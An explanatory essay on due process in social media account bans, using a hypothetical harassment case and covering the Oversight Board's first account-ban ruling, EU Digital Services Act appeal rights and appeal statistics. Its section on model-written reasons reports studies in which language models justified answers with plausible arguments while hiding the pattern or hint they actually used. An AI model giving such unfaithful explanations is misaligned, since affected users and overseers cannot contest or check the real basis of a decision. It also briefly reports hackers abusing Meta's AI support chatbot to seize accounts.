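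If Dan denies the threat, the probability falls to about 1% and the reviewer lifts the mute, unless a message or log contradicts him. If he confirms it, the probability rises to 50%, and the reviewer can extend the mute and ask Dan who else was on the call. If one more person independently confirms the threat, the probability reaches 90%, just short of the 91% needed for a ban. A case that close to the threshold should go to a more senior reviewer, who can examine Leo's exact words and how much the invented inputs would have to change to reverse the decision.

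Dan may also not answer. The reviewer can infer little from his silence, because frightened people and people with nothing to report both ignore messages from a platform. The reviewer can renew the mute once and send Dan instructions for blocking Leo, which he can do without providing evidence.

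## Notice, reasons and appeal for both sides

If the platform mutes contact between Leo and Dan, Leo will find out the first time he tries to message Dan. What the platform owes him at that point is a question of due process, the fair procedure a person can expect when someone with power over them takes something away. Due process normally includes notice of the accusation, a chance to answer it, an impartial decision, reasons and a way to appeal. Dan and Maya are also owed a fair procedure, because wrongly closing a true report leaves the target of the abuse without protection.

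### Law, promises and scale

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process restrains governments, not private companies. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court decided how much process a government owes by comparing what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and how much of a burden the safeguard would be. A platform can make the same comparison voluntarily, but an American user generally has only the rights in the terms of service, which usually let the company close accounts. EU law imposes several procedural duties on platforms.

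Companies have also signed up to voluntary standards. The best known are the Santa Clara Principles, which a group of civil society organisations and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021. Under the first version, companies should publish how much content they remove, tell each affected user why, and offer an appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision. Meta has endorsed the principles, according to SMEX, a digital rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa. No regulator enforces them.

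A private company also has reasons to offer less process than a court. It can't compel witnesses to answer, it handles far more disputes, and many of its accounts don't belong to real people. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, point out that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, so a platform can't give each a human hearing. They would ideally require human review before a permanent ban on an established account run by a person, and accept bulk penalties for automated accounts. This is practical, but it gives the least protection to new users, whose accounts look most like bots.

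Criminal procedure protects the accused from the power of the state. A platform also judges between two users, so extra procedure for the accused can delay protection for the other user.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, is its first ruling on a permanently disabled account.

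In 2025 Meta closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Meta also sent the Oversight Board a post that aimed an anti-gay slur at politicians, and a photograph of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport. The photograph's caption called for the couple to be deported as members of a religious minority. The Board found that the caption also gave a false location.

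Meta did not review the bullseye posts until the journalist complained to employees she knew, who escalated her case twice. After the first review, Meta removed the sexual insult and gave the account a strike, its term for a recorded violation. Reviewers identified the threats only in the second review, and Meta then closed the account and others linked to the same man. The Board upheld the ban and all five removals. It found the threats credible, saw no public interest in the two posts, and noted that earlier penalties had not changed the man's behaviour.

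The Board relied partly on evidence that Meta may not have had when it should have removed the posts. The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence and was stalking her offline, and the Board kept some of her details secret for her safety. It received no statement from him, because Meta had brought the case. Not hearing from him did little harm here, since anyone could see the bullseyes. In Leo's case, the only evidence could be an accusation he never got to answer.

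The Oversight Board criticised Meta on behalf of both the journalist and the man. Meta's delay exposed the journalist to "intolerable risk", and a user without friends at the company would have had no recourse. The Board argued that the delay also harmed the man, because earlier action could have given him more chances to understand the rules and change.

This second criticism is weaker, since Meta had already restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the Board counted his persistence against him. But those restrictions only stopped him broadcasting live, which had nothing to do with these posts, and Instagram had no penalty between that and permanent closure. Meta's published rules were also inconsistent, since a user could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes according to one page and after ten according to another.

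The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, most from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and others said strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban. The Board also noted complaints about appeals that failed within moments, though it called many of these experiences anecdotal. Like the petition about Meta's bans, the comments can't show how often bans are wrong.

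*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost 20 years of memories when Meta closed her accounts, and could reach only chatbots. According to SmarterArticles, Meta closed her appeal within minutes and told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she believed included human support, but got another chatbot. Meta has not publicly explained the ban, which may have been justified, but Ault can't contest the reason for it without knowing what it is.

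The decision sets out five principles for all social media companies:

- Publish clear rules on which violations lead to gradual penalties and which to immediate closure.
- Give detailed reasons for each ban, including any part played by automation or a government request, and keep them available after the account closes.
- Share information with other companies about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
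- Let users explain their appeals in writing, and give borderline cases priority for human review.
- Publish how many accounts the company bans, under which rules and in which regions and languages.

The third principle carries a risk that the others don't. If one company wrongly marked an account as threatening, the user could lose accounts on several platforms. Companies should share threats they can document, such as the bullseye posts, and leave out unverified allegations like Maya's.

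Meta had promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to implement the Oversight Board's decision. The Board upheld the ban, which left little to implement, and made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. In mid-June the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) still listed Meta's implementation as upcoming.

Meta has since referred another ban to the Oversight Board, which announced the case on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Two users reported an Instagram account for hateful conduct. Its only post was its profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. The human reviewer found that the picture broke a different rule, against supporting dangerous organisations. If a platform told users only what a reporter had alleged, they could end up responding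 to the wrong allegation. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases, so this one may produce the first.

### What EU law guarantees

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to send a statement of reasons when it restricts a user because of material they provided. The statement must cover the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, whether a notice prompted it, whether the host used automated tools, which law or term the user broke, and how to challenge the decision. It must also be specific enough for the user to do so. A one-line reason like Ault's would fall well short of these requirements in the EU.

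Under Article 20, all but small platforms must offer a free internal appeal for at least six months after a decision, both to people whose notices they rejected and to people they penalised. The platform must give reasons for its answer and reverse a decision that the appeal shows to be wrong. In the text that Prighter reproduces, the platform must decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. A model may therefore draft the answer, but the platform would probably be breaking the rule if staff approved drafts without reading them, much as Uber's token human involvement was not enough in the Amsterdam drivers' case.

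Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind it.

Like the rules on notices, these rights concern information that users provide. A ban over Leo's messages would clearly qualify, but a ban over an unrecorded call might not. Maya might have no right to appeal if the platform closed her report. A platform should offer the same procedure in all these cases, since it is most likely to make mistakes in cases it can't check.

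### How often appeals succeed

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, at 39.1% of 45.3 million appeals, including partial reversals, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the largest platforms' own reports. The two totals may not cover the same services. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Google Search received 17.8 million appeals and did not publish the results.

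Reversal rates on appeal do not measure how often the original decisions were wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly banned people appeal and 4% of the others do, the platform receives 63 appeals, of which 25 are justified. A perfect appeal process would reverse about 40% of the appealed bans, although only 5% of all the bans were wrong.

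A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, or it may correct fewer. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the largest platforms' 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" appeals in that half-year. Together, those platforms imposed only 438 for unfounded notices. The threat of suspension may deter some people with valid appeals.

Very few people go to an outside body. The same tally records 14,989 such disputes, and 85.5% of those decided went against the platform. Many of those losses probably occurred because the platform sent no evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed material. Users won 88% of decisions overall, but 59%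 of those where the Centre could review the material.

| Disputes in which the Centre reviewed the material | Decisions | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |
| Reported post left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Post removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | under 150 | 35% |
| Harassment: reported post left up | 79 | 37% |
| Harassment: post removed | 40 | 43% |

Platforms fared better than average in harassment disputes, whichever side complained, but those samples are small. The account figure is also weak evidence, because Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of its more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes, and those cases may not have been typical.

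The Centre normally asks for the last post that led to the suspension. A ban over an unrecorded call has no such post, so an outside body could review it only if the platform sent the evidence record. The Centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, two frequent complaints in the comments to the Oversight Board. Its decisions take 65 days on average, and platforms often ignore them. The Centre had made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

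Reporters seem to appeal much less than penalised users. On Tumblr, 42% of penalised users' appeals succeeded in the second half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*. For the first half of that year, Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists two valid appeals from reporters, both unsuccessful, and 159 invalid submissions, typically new reports. Some reporters may not know they can appeal, and others may never have learned why the company rejected their report.

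### Telling Leo enough without exposing Dan

Leo can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is, but almost any useful detail would identify Dan. Article 17 lets a platform name the person who filed a notice only where strictly necessary, which protects Maya much better than Dan. Leo knows whom he spoke to last night, so "a threat in a voice call last night" points to Dan even if the platform leaves out his name.

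Leo would then probably assume that Dan had reported him, though Dan reported nothing and may not know that Maya did. A second-hand report can therefore put someone at risk of retaliation without their consent. The mute creates the same risk, because Leo will notice which friend he can't reach. The platform should contact Dan before the mute starts, or at the same time if the danger is urgent, and explain what Leo will be able to work out.

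A vaguer notice helps Dan less than it might seem to, because it hides the details mainly if Leo is innocent. If Leo made the threat, he will know the notice is about Dan unless he threatens people often. If he didn't, he will have no idea what to answer.

The platform has three main options for what to disclose.

| Option | What Leo learns | What he can do | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Maya's report, both names and Dan's statement | Dispute each claim and point out a quarrel or a mistake | Identifies Dan and Maya and shows Leo what each of them wrote |
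| Summary of the allegation | Which call, the alleged words and what the platform checked | Explain the words, name other people on the call, send messages | Identifies Dan in practice, but usually not Maya |
| Disclosure to a neutral reviewer only | That someone reported a threat | Deny it | Lowest, though a guilty Leo may still guess |

The invented figures show how much the summary can help Leo. Suppose Dan has confirmed the threat, so the probability that Leo made it is 50%. If Leo knows only that someone reported a threat, he can do little but deny it, which lowers the probability to 47%. If he knows which call it was, he can reply that Sam was also on the call. If Sam is as reliable as Dan and tells the moderator that Leo made no threat, the probability drops to 10%.

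British courts have used the third option in terrorism cases, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see secret evidence and argue for someone who can't see it. In 2009 the House of Lords, following the European Court of Human Rights, ruled that a suspect under a control order, which restricted movement and contacts, must be told enough to instruct the advocate. In 2011 the Supreme Court accepted less disclosure in an employee's discrimination claim, partly because the employee's liberty wasn't at stake. A platform can likewise disclose more when the penalty is heavier.

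Unlike a special advocate, a platform's neutral reviewer usually works for the platform, and nobody argues for Leo. An outside body would be more independent, but the platform would have to send it private material. Courthouse News reports that YouTube initially refused to share user data with Appeals Centre Europe without privacy safeguards. The two have since reached an agreement.

For the three-day mute, Leo needs only a short notice that the platform has paused his contact with Dan and made no finding against him, with the pause's end date and how to object. Before a ban, he should get the summary and time to answer. The platform can leave out Maya's name, because her account adds almost nothing once Dan has given his own.

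The platform should ask Dan's permission before it describes the call to Leo. If Dan refuses, it shouldn't ban Leo based on Dan's account. The drawback is that an abuser who frightens witnesses could avoid a ban. But the mute requires much less evidence, and Dan can block Leo himself. The notice should warn Leo that pressuring anyone over the report is a separate violation. Any such messages on the platform would leave a record, unlike the original call.

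Leo might also seek the record under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people request the personal data a company holds about them and any available information about its source. The company can withhold parts if disclosing them would harm other people's rights. A platform should store identifying details about Maya and Dan separately from the claims about Leo, so it can answer such a request without exposing them.

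Maya can't learn everything either. If Dan tells the moderator that there was no threat, the platform should tell her that it took no further action, but not what Dan said. He may have contradicted her because he was frightened, or because he had exaggerated when he talked to her.

### Reasons written by a model

Huang lists writing good explanations of decisions among the ways language models could help moderation. A model can cheaply produce a polite, specific reason in the user's own language, but it may not be the real reason. In experiments by Arnold and colleagues, for example, models cited the lack of a track record far more often for some participants than for others who also had none.

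In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions and justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that newer models, which write out their reasoning before answering, also often used a hint in the question without mentioning it.

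A false explanation would harm Leo because he can rebut only the reason he receives. If the notice cited the alleged words but the model's decision had depended on how frightened Maya sounded, he could disprove that allegation and still lose.

A platform can avoid much of this problem by having software choose the measure from the evidence record and generate the reason from the same evidence, instead of asking a model to justify the decision afterwards. The reason might be "three people on the call each confirmed the threat". A model can then put it into plain language, and a check can reject any version that adds a claim. Testers can also delete the evidence for the stated reason and run the decision again. If the outcome is the same, either another reason was sufficient and belonged in the notice, or the stated reason was not the real one.

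### An appeal to the same model

The Oversight Board considers an appeal ineffective if it puts the decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. Suppose a model wrongly bans 100 people and all of them appeal. An independent reviewer who is right nine times in ten would reinstate 90. Rerunning the model on the same text would reinstate few, mostly through random variation in cases near the threshold. That variation could also reverse correct bans.

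A different model would be better, but its errors may be correlated with the first model's. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

A meaningful appeal needs new information, a different reviewer or both. The European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram's appeals did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. SMEX cites an October 2025 recommendation by the Board that human reviewers should not hear appeals against their own decisions. It also makes sense not to use a model to review appeals against its own decisions.

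A new reviewer adds little to a case about an unrecorded call unless there is new evidence. An appeal helps Leo mainly if the reviewer contacts Sam, and Maya mainly if Dan answers this time.

An automated appeal channel also needs protection from attackers. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A model can collect and organise an appellant's evidence, but the platform should confirm the person's identity outside the chat before restoring an account or changing access to it.

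The platform should also avoid irreversible steps until the appeal ends. When Meta refused Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal, it warned her that her information would be "permanently deleted" and that she could not request another review. Skeadas and colleagues suggest considering temporary restrictions during an appeal, weighing the rights and risks of everyone involved. For example, the platform could suspend Leo's account but keep all its data, while Dan stays protected. If the appeal succeeds, the platform must also stop its systems from repeating the mistake. Constantin describes an influencer whom Meta reinstated, banned again days later over copyright, and reinstated once more.

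### Legitimacy and accuracy

Huang argues that moderation should aim for legitimacy as well as accuracy, where legitimacy means that people can justify and accept the platform's power over them. Platforms can't point to a constitution or an election to justify their power, as governments can. People may also disagree about what an accurate decision would be in hard cases. Huang counts dissents in 26 of the 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in 20 years. Huang still considers accuracy, speed and openness most important in easy cases, but puts giving reasons and allowing participation first in hard ones.

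The argument fits disputes about values better than disputes about facts. People can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is hateful, but Leo either said the words to Dan or he didn't. Huang includes complicated facts among the hard cases, but a factual question can have a right answer even when there isn't enough evidence to find it. Banning an innocent person is still a mistake, no matter how good the reasons given or how many chances the person had to respond.

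Fair procedure can also make people accept bad decisions. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some participants could give their opinion on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. They still rated the procedure fairer than participants who could not give an opinion. A platform could exploit this with an appeal form that nobody reads, or with a model that writes sympathetic refusals. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that appeals work. A better test is to submit appeals against decisions known to be wrong and count how many the platform reverses.

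A defender of Huang's view could reply that fair treatment also improves accuracy. People who expect a platform to listen are probably more willing to report abuse and to answer a moderator's questions, and in a case like Dan's those answers are most of the evidence. But extra steps that make the process seem legitimate to the accused can harm the target if they delay protection. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case needed someone at Meta to look at two pictures promptly, and a better explanation afterwards would not have made her safer in the meantime.
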